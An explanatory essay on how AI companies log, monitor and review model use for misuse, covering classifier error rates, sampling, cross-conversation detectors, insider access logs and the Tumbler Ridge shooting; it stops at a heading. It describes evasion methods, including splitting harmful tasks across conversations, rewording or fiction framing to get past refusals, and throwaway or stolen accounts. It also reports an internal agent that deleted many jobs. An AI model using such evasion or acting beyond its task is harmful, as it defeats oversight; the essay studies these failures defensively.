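Test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic. In the test by Alfano and colleagues, 45% of the conversations included something harmful, and about 93% of the activation monitor's flags at the 5% setting were right. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 0.2% of the flags would be right. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 93% precision for a product whose flags would almost always be wrong in use.

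Legitimate users also differ from one service to another. With its threshold fixed at the 5% setting, the activation monitor flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions from ordinary coding work, 6.9% of harmless conversations from real deployments and 19.3% of those supplied by Gray Swan, a security testing firm. The last figure is imprecise, but the range is so wide that a single false positive rate is nearly meaningless. Detection also varied. At the strict setting, the monitor caught 92% of harmful conversations from the simulated attacks but only 73% of those from real deployments.

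Prompt length alone can make a detector unreliable. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts of computer code, because a few harmful lines barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, wrongly flagged 1% of short ordinary prompts but 82% of long ones.

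The published error rates also depend on how the chunks were labelled. The Reflection AI study excluded chunks that its AI judge couldn't clearly label as harmful or harmless. Human reviewers would probably spend most of their time on these ambiguous chunks, so the published error rates may be too low. Other labelling errors may make the false positive rate too high. When the researchers looked at chunks from harmful conversations that the monitor had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, many did seem harmful.

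A company could answer most of these doubts by publishing the share of live flags that its reviewers upheld, but companies rarely do. Mariaccia and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had publicly evaluated the in-house monitors of the main AI companies. Later papers from Google and Reflection AI partly address this, but with results from the companies' own test sets. Transparency pages tend to give totals, such as the 126,597 reports to the US child protection centre that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of 2026.

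### How many flags can people read?

Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes to read a flagged conversation with its context and does this for six hours a day, getting through 36 flags. If the million conversations in the worked example arrive every day, the company needs about 1,390 reviewers for the classifier with a 5% false positive rate and 30 for the one with 0.1%. Adding the second stage to the better classifier reduces this to three reviewers, provided the second stage is software.

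Low precision may also make reviewers less careful. With 540 flags for each real case, a reviewer would find misuse about once every 15 working days. After dismissing 500 flags in a row, they may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a "small team" reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and its members can ban accounts. The summary of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. We would expect such a backlog from the arithmetic of false positives, but having too few reviewers could also cause it.

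A shortage of reviewers quickly delays reviews. Ten reviewers would read 360 of the better classifier's 1,093 daily flags and leave 733 unread. After a month, about 22,000 flags would be waiting. Reading the highest scores first would help only if the scores reflect urgency, and a classifier trained to recognise fraud won't necessarily rank a fraud in progress above an old one. Some conversations could also pass their retention period before anyone opened them.

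AI reviewers can read far more logs than people can. OpenAI has used them to look for faults in its own models across millions of conversations in several languages. The reviewers explained what had gone wrong, quoted the evidence, and found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. The same method should work at the same scale for finding misuse, though the task is different because users may be trying to deceive the reviewer.

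After-the-fact review suits AI reviewers because nobody is waiting for an answer. The AI judge that labelled the Reflection AI data made several calls to a language model for each chunk. It applied a fixed set of policy questions, with more specific ones added when its answers were uncertain. This would be too slow to run before every reply, but a company could run it overnight on the day's flags.

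But an AI reviewer is also a classifier with its own false positive rate, so the formula still applies. If it read all million conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, people would still receive 1,000 false flags. It may also repeat the first classifier's mistakes, especially if both come from the same model. The company would need people to read a sample of the flags the AI reviewer dismissed, since no one would otherwise check those decisions.

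### Sampling what nobody flagged

To estimate how much misuse the classifier missed, reviewers need a random sample, and it has to be a large one.

If a share p of all conversations is misuse, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So a reviewer who finds no misuse in n random conversations can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.1%, or 1,000 cases per million conversations.

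By the same rule, if 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At 36 a day, that takes about 833 working days. Auditors of FBI searches could learn much more from samples of a few hundred, because several per cent of the searches they read broke the rules.

Checking the detection rate is harder still. The classifier in the worked example misses seven cases among some 950,000 unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 136,000. Reviewers would need to read about 407,000 random conversations to be fairly sure of seeing at least one. AI reviewers could read that many, but with a false positive rate of 0.1% they would flag about 400 harmless conversations along with the three or so real cases.

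A company can do better by sampling unevenly. It might read 1 in 10 of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the difference. This finds misuse that the classifier narrowly missed without much reading. It doesn't help much with misuse that the classifier scored as entirely innocent, which includes any harm that nobody thought to train it on.

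The 3/n limit also applies to false positives. At the strict setting, Kimi K3 flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions. By the 3/n rule, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.09%. The slightly more cautious formula that Alfano and colleagues used gives an upper limit of 0.12%, or 1,200 false flags per million harmless sessions.

This assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they read it. If they recognise only half of it, finding none in the sample supports a limit of 6/n, not 3/n.

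### Inspecting people who respond to inspection

The share of misuse in a random sample doesn't depend on where the company usually looks. But people who misuse a service may notice which requests get checked and switch to others. Audit games are mathematical models of this situation. An inspector with limited time first chooses how often to inspect each kind of activity. A potential violator learns these odds and then does whatever benefits them most. Two of the hospital studies described earlier, *Get Your Workload in Order* and *To Warn or Not to Warn*, are part of this research.

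In the simplest version, a person gains G from misuse if nobody inspects it and loses L if someone does. The person expects no net gain from misuse when the chance of inspection is at least G / (G + L).

In an invented example, a company receives 100 flags for fraud and 100 for malicious software each day. Its reviewers can read 80 flags a day, and they always recognise misuse when they see it.

| | Gain if not inspected | Loss if inspected | Inspection rate needed |
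|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $100 | $300 | 25% |
| Malicious software | $300 | $300 | 50% |

Reading 25 fraud flags and 50 malware flags, chosen at random, makes both kinds of misuse unprofitable and leaves five of the 80 inspections unused. An even split of 40 and 40 would leave malware profitable, because at a 40% inspection rate a malware author still expects to gain 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $300 = $60 per attempt. Spending all 80 on malware, because it is more harmful, would make fraud free of risk for those who commit it and attract people to it.

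Reviewers have to choose flags at random. If they always read the 50 malware flags with the highest scores, malware authors who learned to keep their scores low would face no risk of inspection, even though the average inspection rate would still be 50%.

The weak point for an AI company is L. The $300 might represent a paid account, a verified phone number and some weeks of work. Reviewers would have to read at least 83% of the fraud flags to deter a fraudster who uses throwaway accounts worth $20. Making new accounts harder to open could therefore deter more fraud than hiring reviewers. The model also assumes that people know the inspection rates and weigh their chances, which is doubtful for someone acting in anger or delusion.

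### What a false flag costs the person flagged

In many false flags, a stranger reads a private conversation and dismisses the flag, and the user never finds out. In other cases the user loses an answer, a day's work or the whole account. Someone who has built a business on an AI model may lose income until the AI company reverses the decision.

Even with a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation, a person who has 200 conversations a year has an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent. A company that banned people after a single flag would lose many of its most active customers.

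False positives also fall unevenly across users. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach had worked, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The people most likely to be wrongly flagged are students and defenders, whose work society presumably wants to encourage. Errors about the same person are probably not independent either, because someone whose job involves suspicious-looking prompts will send them every day.

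Appeals let users correct some mistakes. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. People banned for breaking the usage policy can usually still export their data or delete the account.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts. About 3.5% of them appealed, and 11% of those appeals succeeded, so Anthropic overturned 0.4% of all the bans. If every overturned ban was a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong. If the accounts that appealed were typical of all banned accounts, about 1.2 million bans were wrong.

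The true figure is probably between these, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, while someone with a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to. But some wrongly banned users will have switched to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers may have rejected some valid appeals.

Appeals against online platforms in the EU succeed far more often. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally in the Act's first two years. These decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, so they aren't a fair comparison for Anthropic's bans. A lower success rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because a company with careful reviewers and a company that rejects nearly every appeal unread could both report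 3%.

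## Users and insiders who avoid detection

People who want to misuse an AI model can avoid review by keeping their queries out of the log, having them logged under someone else's identity, or sending queries that look ordinary individually. Employees can do the same, and a few can also change the log.

| What fails | Outside user | Insider | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log doesn't contain the query | Runs a model at home | Uses a tool that the log doesn't cover | Comparing the log with an independent record |
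| The log points to the wrong person | Opens a new account | Uses a colleague's login | Account linking and identity checks |
| The query looks legitimate on its own | Spreads one aim over many conversations | Misuses access that the job requires | Monitoring across sessions and accounts |

### Queries outside the log

An AI company can't log what people do with another company's model or with one they run on their own computers. De Mello Barreto points out that banned users can switch providers or use several at once, and favours a central reporting system through which developers could warn one another, even about attempts that failed. Such a system would help only among the companies that took part, and it couldn't cover models run on personal devices. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's account of its own risks, the security blogger at ai.rud.is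 considers GLM 5.3 as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and notes that GLM 5.3 has no such restrictions. The blogger gives no test results, but if the comparison is right, a determined criminal would lose little by switching to GLM 5.3.

Companies can close gaps in their own services. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). One reason is that the requests behind a cyberattack or weapons project may look harmless until someone reads them together (ai.rud.is).

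A much larger gap arose by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It affected about 50,000 people whom outside vendors had hired to give feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting also stopped the software from recording flags, so reviewers received none.

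Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts. A Claude model reread every message these people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately asked for harmful content. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring only if the model was good at spotting misuse, and The Next Web doesn't mention whether anyone checked the transcripts the model didn't flag. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there are other, similar problems it doesn't know about.

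### New accounts, shared accounts and stolen keys

Someone who opens a new account starts with no query history. For example, the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

Companies look for banned users' new accounts by comparing signals that are harder to replace than an email address, such as payment cards, phone numbers, devices and network addresses. A match is stronger evidence when fewer unrelated accounts would also match. Suppose a banned user returns through a university network that 2,000 accounts share. The network address alone would also match 1,999 innocent accounts. If 1 in 500 unrelated accounts has the same device profile, about four innocent accounts would match on both signals. A shared payment card might then identify the banned user's account. The estimate of four assumes that the two signals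 are independent, which would be wrong if the university had issued everyone the same laptop.

OpenAI uses phone numbers in this way. One number can verify the first API key (the credential that software uses to reach a model) for up to three accounts, and deleting an account doesn't reset the limit. OpenAI removes the number from a permanently deleted ChatGPT account after 30 days so that the user can register with it again, but it doesn't promise to do this if it had disabled the account for a violation. The company also receives information from security partners to prevent fraud and abuse.

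These methods make it harder to return but don't prevent it. When Anthropic banned one pool of model-copying accounts, the traffic moved to another. The methods also work badly when several people use one login. OpenAI's rules restrict accounts to individual use, but a company can't easily tell whether two devices on an account belong to two people or to one person with a laptop and a phone.

A company can vet customers before giving them access to its riskiest capabilities. Anthropic offers some models, including Claude Mythos 5, only to approved partners. A customer who is banned then loses much more than a throwaway account, and the company has an organisation it can contact for an explanation.

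Checking an organisation doesn't establish who is using its credentials. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but had not detected it before the tip. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer, and caught several of them only by examining many requests over time.

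### One harmful aim, many harmless conversations

A user can split a harmful project across ten conversations, as the espionage group did when it divided its attacks into small tasks. If thousands of honest people make the same individual requests, a reviewer could correctly judge each conversation harmless and still miss the project.

AI models also have difficulty recognizing a harmful task that is split across several requests when they decide whether to refuse. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models two harmful tasks in 1,080 automated runs, and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. On average, 18.7% of runs succeeded when one prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the requests came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each request went to a separate conversation. Splitting the task made little difference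 for two of the models.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a running inventory of what each user has obtained:

1. Experts choose types of attack and list the components that each one needs.
2. For each conversation, a language model reads only the AI's answers and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0).
3. Software adds the marks to the user's inventory. A component stays marked once it has appeared, however often it appears again.
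4. Software flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the components for any attack.

Here is an invented user, for an attack with four components and a threshold of three.

| Conversation | Components in this conversation (A, B, C, D) | User's inventory | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | No |
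| 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Yes |

Magnet examines the model's answers rather than the user's requests, because a user can easily lie about the purpose of a request. Answers are harder to disguise, since a web page that collects passwords does so whatever reason the user gave.

The researchers tested Magnet on 336 scenarios. The attacks came from their own automated runs, and the other scenarios were a mixture of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. They compared Magnet with a detector that judged each conversation separately and with a "compression" detector, which picked a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together. All three used the same language model. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 other cases. F1 is an average of precision and detection rate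 that falls sharply if either is low.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False flags | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 75 | 93 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 121 | 47 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 | 42 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Looking across conversations clearly helped, since both detectors that did so caught over 45 more attacks than the one that didn't. Magnet and compression differed by only five attacks, which could easily be chance. Magnet's advantage was clearer in a test that cluttered users' histories, where it caught 66% of attacks at the highest level of clutter, compared with 43% for compression.

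Magnet missed a quarter of the attacks, even though the simulated attackers weren't trying to evade it and each used only one account. It also raised six false alarms, a false positive rate of about 3.6%. At these rates, if 1 user in 10,000 were carrying out such an attack, only about 1 flag in 480 would be correct.

The inventory could also cause more false flags as accounts get older, because it never shrinks. Suppose an attack has three components, each of which turns up in 2% of a web developer's ordinary conversations. The developer has a 4% chance of having collected all three after 20 conversations, and a 95% chance after 200. A company could make components expire after a few months, but an attacker could then wait for one component to expire before asking for the next.

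Magnet also finds only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. Isak and Dressman acknowledge this and suggest that later versions track payment methods, devices or network addresses instead of a single user ID.

### Comparing requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that links accounts by what their users ask for, even if the accounts don't share a payment card or device. It gives each new request a suspicion score, converts the text into an embedding and assigns the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all users. One moderately suspicious request doesn't trigger anything, but when a cluster has enough of them from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and checks whether they belong to one attack.

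The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, so some attacks were already well under way when they were detected.

| Ordinary conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
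| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts was better at both levels of traffic, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. Even the harder test had one harmful conversation for every 100 ordinary ones, which is probably a far higher proportion than in a real service. At the same error rate, a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them.

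Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor was also good at catching users who tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, because they reused similar wording under different user IDs. Brown and colleagues conclude that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence.

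This monitor runs while users wait, so it compares each request only with a summary of each cluster. An overnight review could compare individual requests, which should find weaker connections, but some attacks would be over by morning.

### The clerk who opened 763,000 records

Insiders differ in what they can do with the log. An ordinary authorised user can only add entries to it. A reviewer can read other people's entries, and an administrator may be able to alter them, delete them or switch off recording.

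A hospital clerk in Florida, an example of the first group, sold details of car-accident patients to a manager of two chiropractic clinics. The manager's staff then phoned the patients to offer treatment and legal services. *Detecting and Investigating Unauthorized Access to Electronic Health Records*, a case study from CMS, the agency that runs US public health insurance, describes the scheme. CMS says it ran for three years because of a failure to monitor staff access, although the dates it gives, from late 2009 to October 2011, cover only about two.

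The clerk's job was to register emergency patients, so no single entry in the log was obviously wrong. But someone using the clerk's login had viewed summary information on more than 763,000 patients, while colleagues in the same job normally opened about 12,100 records over the same period. The hospital didn't count how many records each login opened, which would have exposed this.

In July 2011 the hospital fired the clerk for opening the record of a doctor who had died in a shooting in one of its parking garages. It didn't check what else the clerk had opened, and the manager recruited the clerk's wife, who also worked there, to carry on. The next month a nurse complained that a stranger had phoned about her daughter's car accident and offered a lawyer. The hospital searched the log for everyone who had opened the daughter's record and found the wife and another employee. It fired both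 and then examined the log more thoroughly.

Proving who had used the clerk's login was harder than proving misuse, because staff shared passwords and could log in at several computers at once. The hospital therefore compared the log with payroll records and found that the clerk had been on shift at the times of the improper access. The viewing times also showed that the user was looking for car accident patients. Each screen listed ten patients, and the user left most screens within a second but stayed longer on those that included someone from a car accident. The FBI added bank and phone records linking the couple to the manager.

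All three pleaded guilty. The clerk was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, the manager to four years in prison and the wife to two years' probation. The log was excellent evidence once somebody searched it, but a more careful clerk might not have stood out in a simple count of records opened. The hospital identified about 12,000 improperly opened records of accident patients. If the clerk had opened only those in addition to the records needed for normal work, the clerk's total would have been about twice a colleague's instead of 63 times as large.

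### What AI companies record about their own staff

Employees of AI companies use their employers' models heavily. The Next Web reported that nearly 98% of OpenAI's staff use its coding agent. Anthropic has published the most detail about monitoring such use, and ai.rud.is lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's automated monitors reviewed after the fact in the first half of 2026. The monitoring seems designed mainly to catch misbehaving AI agents, but the same transcripts could also reveal misuse by employees.

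| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

After software has filtered out likely false positives, researchers read about 50 cases a week.

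Sampling at these rates can detect repeated misuse but rarely catches a single act. If the monitor picks requests independently at a rate of 0.2%, the chance that it picks at least one of an employee's requests is 18% if the employee sends 100 and 86% if the employee sends 1,000. But if the misuse is visible only when someone reads two particular requests together, the chance that the sample includes both is 0.002 × 0.002, or 4 in a million.

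Anthropic did not log the use of one employee, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

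Companies also record which employees read customers' chats. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read consumer conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It says "we monitor and log all access to user content", but does not say who checks that log or how often. Anthropic blocks staff from reading consumer chats by default. It makes exceptions when users share a chat as feedback and when designated reviewers need it to enforce the usage policy.

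Anthropic offers some of its business customers an access log, which they can use to check when its employees have viewed their content. The log adds an entry within two business days of each view. The entry gives the time, the message's identifier, the employee's department and a reason. A customer that has kept its own list of message identifiers can see which request the employee read.

The entry doesn't name the employee, so a customer can't tell whether ten views came from ten reviewers or from one person snooping. The reason given is also one of only two codes, "safety review" or "incident response". A snooping employee could choose the first, just as FBI staff could once justify a search by picking a reason from a menu. The log also doesn't cover the consumer versions of Claude, whose users are probably the least able to find out that someone has read their chats.

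### Who checks the people who keep the log?

An administrator who can both read chats and delete log entries could snoop without leaving a trace. Separation of duties prevents this by giving the two powers to different people. A related control requires two people to approve a sensitive action. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic requires this for access to model weights, the files that make up a model. It has also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data. Two people can still collude, however, and Anthropic says its protections for weights aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

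Reviewers need checking too, because they may be dishonest or just tired. A company can log their searches, give a random sample of their dismissed flags to a second reviewer, and plant test cases to see whether they notice. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training work, where human reviewers had dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives.

Outsiders can check the whole system if the company gives them enough access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The Long-Term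 Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hadn't done so by August 2026, according to The Next Web.

### A log that exposes changes

None of these people can rely on a log that an administrator has quietly edited. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent editing but makes it detectable, usually with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

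hₙ = H(xₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here xₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its hash and H is the hash function.

In a toy hash chain, each log entry is a number. Its hash is the result of multiplying the previous hash by 37, adding the entry and keeping the last three digits. If the chain starts from 1 and the first entry is 214, the first hash is 37 × 1 + 214 = 251. If the second entry is 580, the calculation gives 37 × 251 + 580 = 9,867, so the second hash is 867.

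| Entry | Original hash | Entry 2 changed to 590 | Entry 2 deleted | Another event happened but nobody logged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 214 | 251 | 251 | 251 | 251 |
| 2: 580 | 867 | 877 | – | 867 |
| 3: 731 | 810 | 180 | 018 | 810 |
| 4: 402 | 372 | 062 | 068 | 372 |

Changing or deleting the second entry changes every later hash. An auditor who recalculates the chain and gets a final hash of 062 or 068 instead of 372 knows that someone has tampered with the log. With only three digits, an administrator could find a different set of entries that also ends in 372. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many possible outputs that nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

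The auditor must have received the original final hash from somewhere the administrator can't reach. Otherwise the administrator could change the second entry, recalculate all the later hashes and present a consistent chain ending in 062. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the first three entries alone form a valid chain ending in 810. A company can guard against both by sending the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. If it sends one every hour, an administrator has at most an hour to alter a new entry undetected.

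The last column of the table is identical to the original because a hash chain protects only what the software recorded. A hash chain would have passed every check even though the FBI's filter searches went unrecorded and Anthropic's contractor flags were missing. It also can't correct a query that someone mislabelled.

To find unlogged activity, an auditor needs a second record that the same administrator doesn't control, such as the hospital's payroll. Some of Anthropic's business customers have one because they encrypt their stored data with a key they manage through their own cloud provider, which logs Anthropic's use of the key. Heavy use of the key with no matching entries in the access log would justify asking questions. But Anthropic's systems hold a key for short periods after fetching it, so an employee may view a message without producing a separate entry in the provider's log.

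## What happens after a flag, and whether review deters misuse

Even a complete, unaltered log doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Software has to detect a suspicious conversation, someone has to judge how serious it is, and the company has to act. OpenAI detected a user's violent conversations with ChatGPT about eight months before the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its staff judged the conversations serious enough for a ban, but the company didn't tell the police, and the user was back on ChatGPT within days.

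### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) analysed the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which began in August 2023 and spanned two accounts. The conversations included more than 28,000 exchanges, according to 凤凰网's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese news report on the analysis. The shooter imagined mass shootings in at least 39 chats and repeatedly discussed suicide, weapons and real violence.

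In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged some of this material and passed it to the team that investigates serious abuse. About 12 employees debated whether to tell the police. Some investigators thought the user might be planning real violence and wanted to contact the Canadian authorities. Managers and lawyers decided against it because they judged the chats to be fantasy and were concerned about the user's privacy, but OpenAI did ban the account.

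Two days later the user logged in through another existing account and continued similar conversations for months. On 10 February 2026 the shooter, then 18, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, and injured more than 25 others.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the outline of these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's software had detected the account, staff had reviewed it, and OpenAI had banned it without a referral because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then told the police about it. The letter doesn't mention the debate among staff, which 凤凰网 reported, citing people familiar with the matter.

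O'Leary describes a system for finding repeat violators, including banned people who try to create new accounts. This user apparently had a spare account already. A check on new registrations would miss it, so a company also has to compare banned accounts with existing ones.

### What the lawsuits claim

In September 2026, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. They claim that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further claim, that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this claim. British Columbia has also sued the company for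 failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

The cases are still in progress. OpenAI has admitted that staff saw violent chats and judged that they didn't show credible and imminent planning. The claim that OpenAI "knew" of a planned attack goes further than that admission. OpenAI denies legal responsibility for the shooter's crimes.

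ChatGPT's own answers are also in dispute. ChatGPT tried to stop or dissuade the user in more than 2,000 messages, and repeatedly suggested doctors or emergency services. But the user sometimes got information about violence by rewording a question, regenerating an answer or presenting the request as fiction. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

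In this case, OpenAI detected the user at least once, but it judged the risk too low to call the police and then failed to notice that the user had returned. We can't tell from this case how often such a process fails, because it became public only after the shooting, and outsiders don't know how many other users wrote similar things in June 2025 and never hurt anyone. OpenAI's decision looks very poor if there were ten such users, but is much easier to understand if there were 10,000. We also can't tell whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since police officers might have visited, found no crime and left.

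### How OpenAI changed its threshold for telling the police

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier OpenAI standard, under which the company might refer a case if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

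The two standards sound almost the same and differ mainly in the evidence reviewers need. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer the account, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun working with these experts "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so the company had probably started to relax its criteria before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention anyone applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Doing so might have reopened the June case in time to act. A company that changes its criteria could recheck its recent borderline cases if it has kept the records.

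### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is a little over two a day for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The announcement doesn't break down the referrals by country or outcome. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI also gave no baseline, so referrals could have risen tenfold after Tumbler Ridge or hardly changed. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many of the other referrals were justified.

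OpenAI lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, so it seems to contact the police about a danger far more often than they contact it. Its reports of child abuse material averaged about 63,000 a quarter in the same period, roughly 300 times the number of referrals. Software can recognise known images, while someone has to judge each threat of violence individually, so the gap doesn't mean that such threats are 300 times rarer.

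*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027. That report will cover the second half of 2026. The most useful figures would be the share of accounts banned for violence that OpenAI referred to the police, how long each referral took, and what the police found.

### Responses short of a referral

OpenAI also has several milder responses, some of which it announced only in October 2026.

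| Response | When OpenAI uses it | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| End the chat | The user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone | The user |
| Pause the account | ChatGPT has ended several chats for this reason | The user (OpenAI is working on notices to parents) |
| Ban the account | The user has broken the rules on violence | The user, and parents with a linked account |
| Alert parents | A teenager with a linked account shows possible signs of acute distress | The parents |
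| Refer to the police | There is an imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

Since autumn 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to a teenager's, though they can't read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported that OpenAI extended these notices in July to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence.

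A parent can lock up a gun or take a child to a doctor, which an AI company can't do. But the notices reach only parents who have linked their accounts, and only if OpenAI detects the problem. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found such a failure. Linked accounts weren't available in June 2025, when the Tumbler Ridge shooter was 17 or 18. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to receive notifications.

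### Should companies refer more people?

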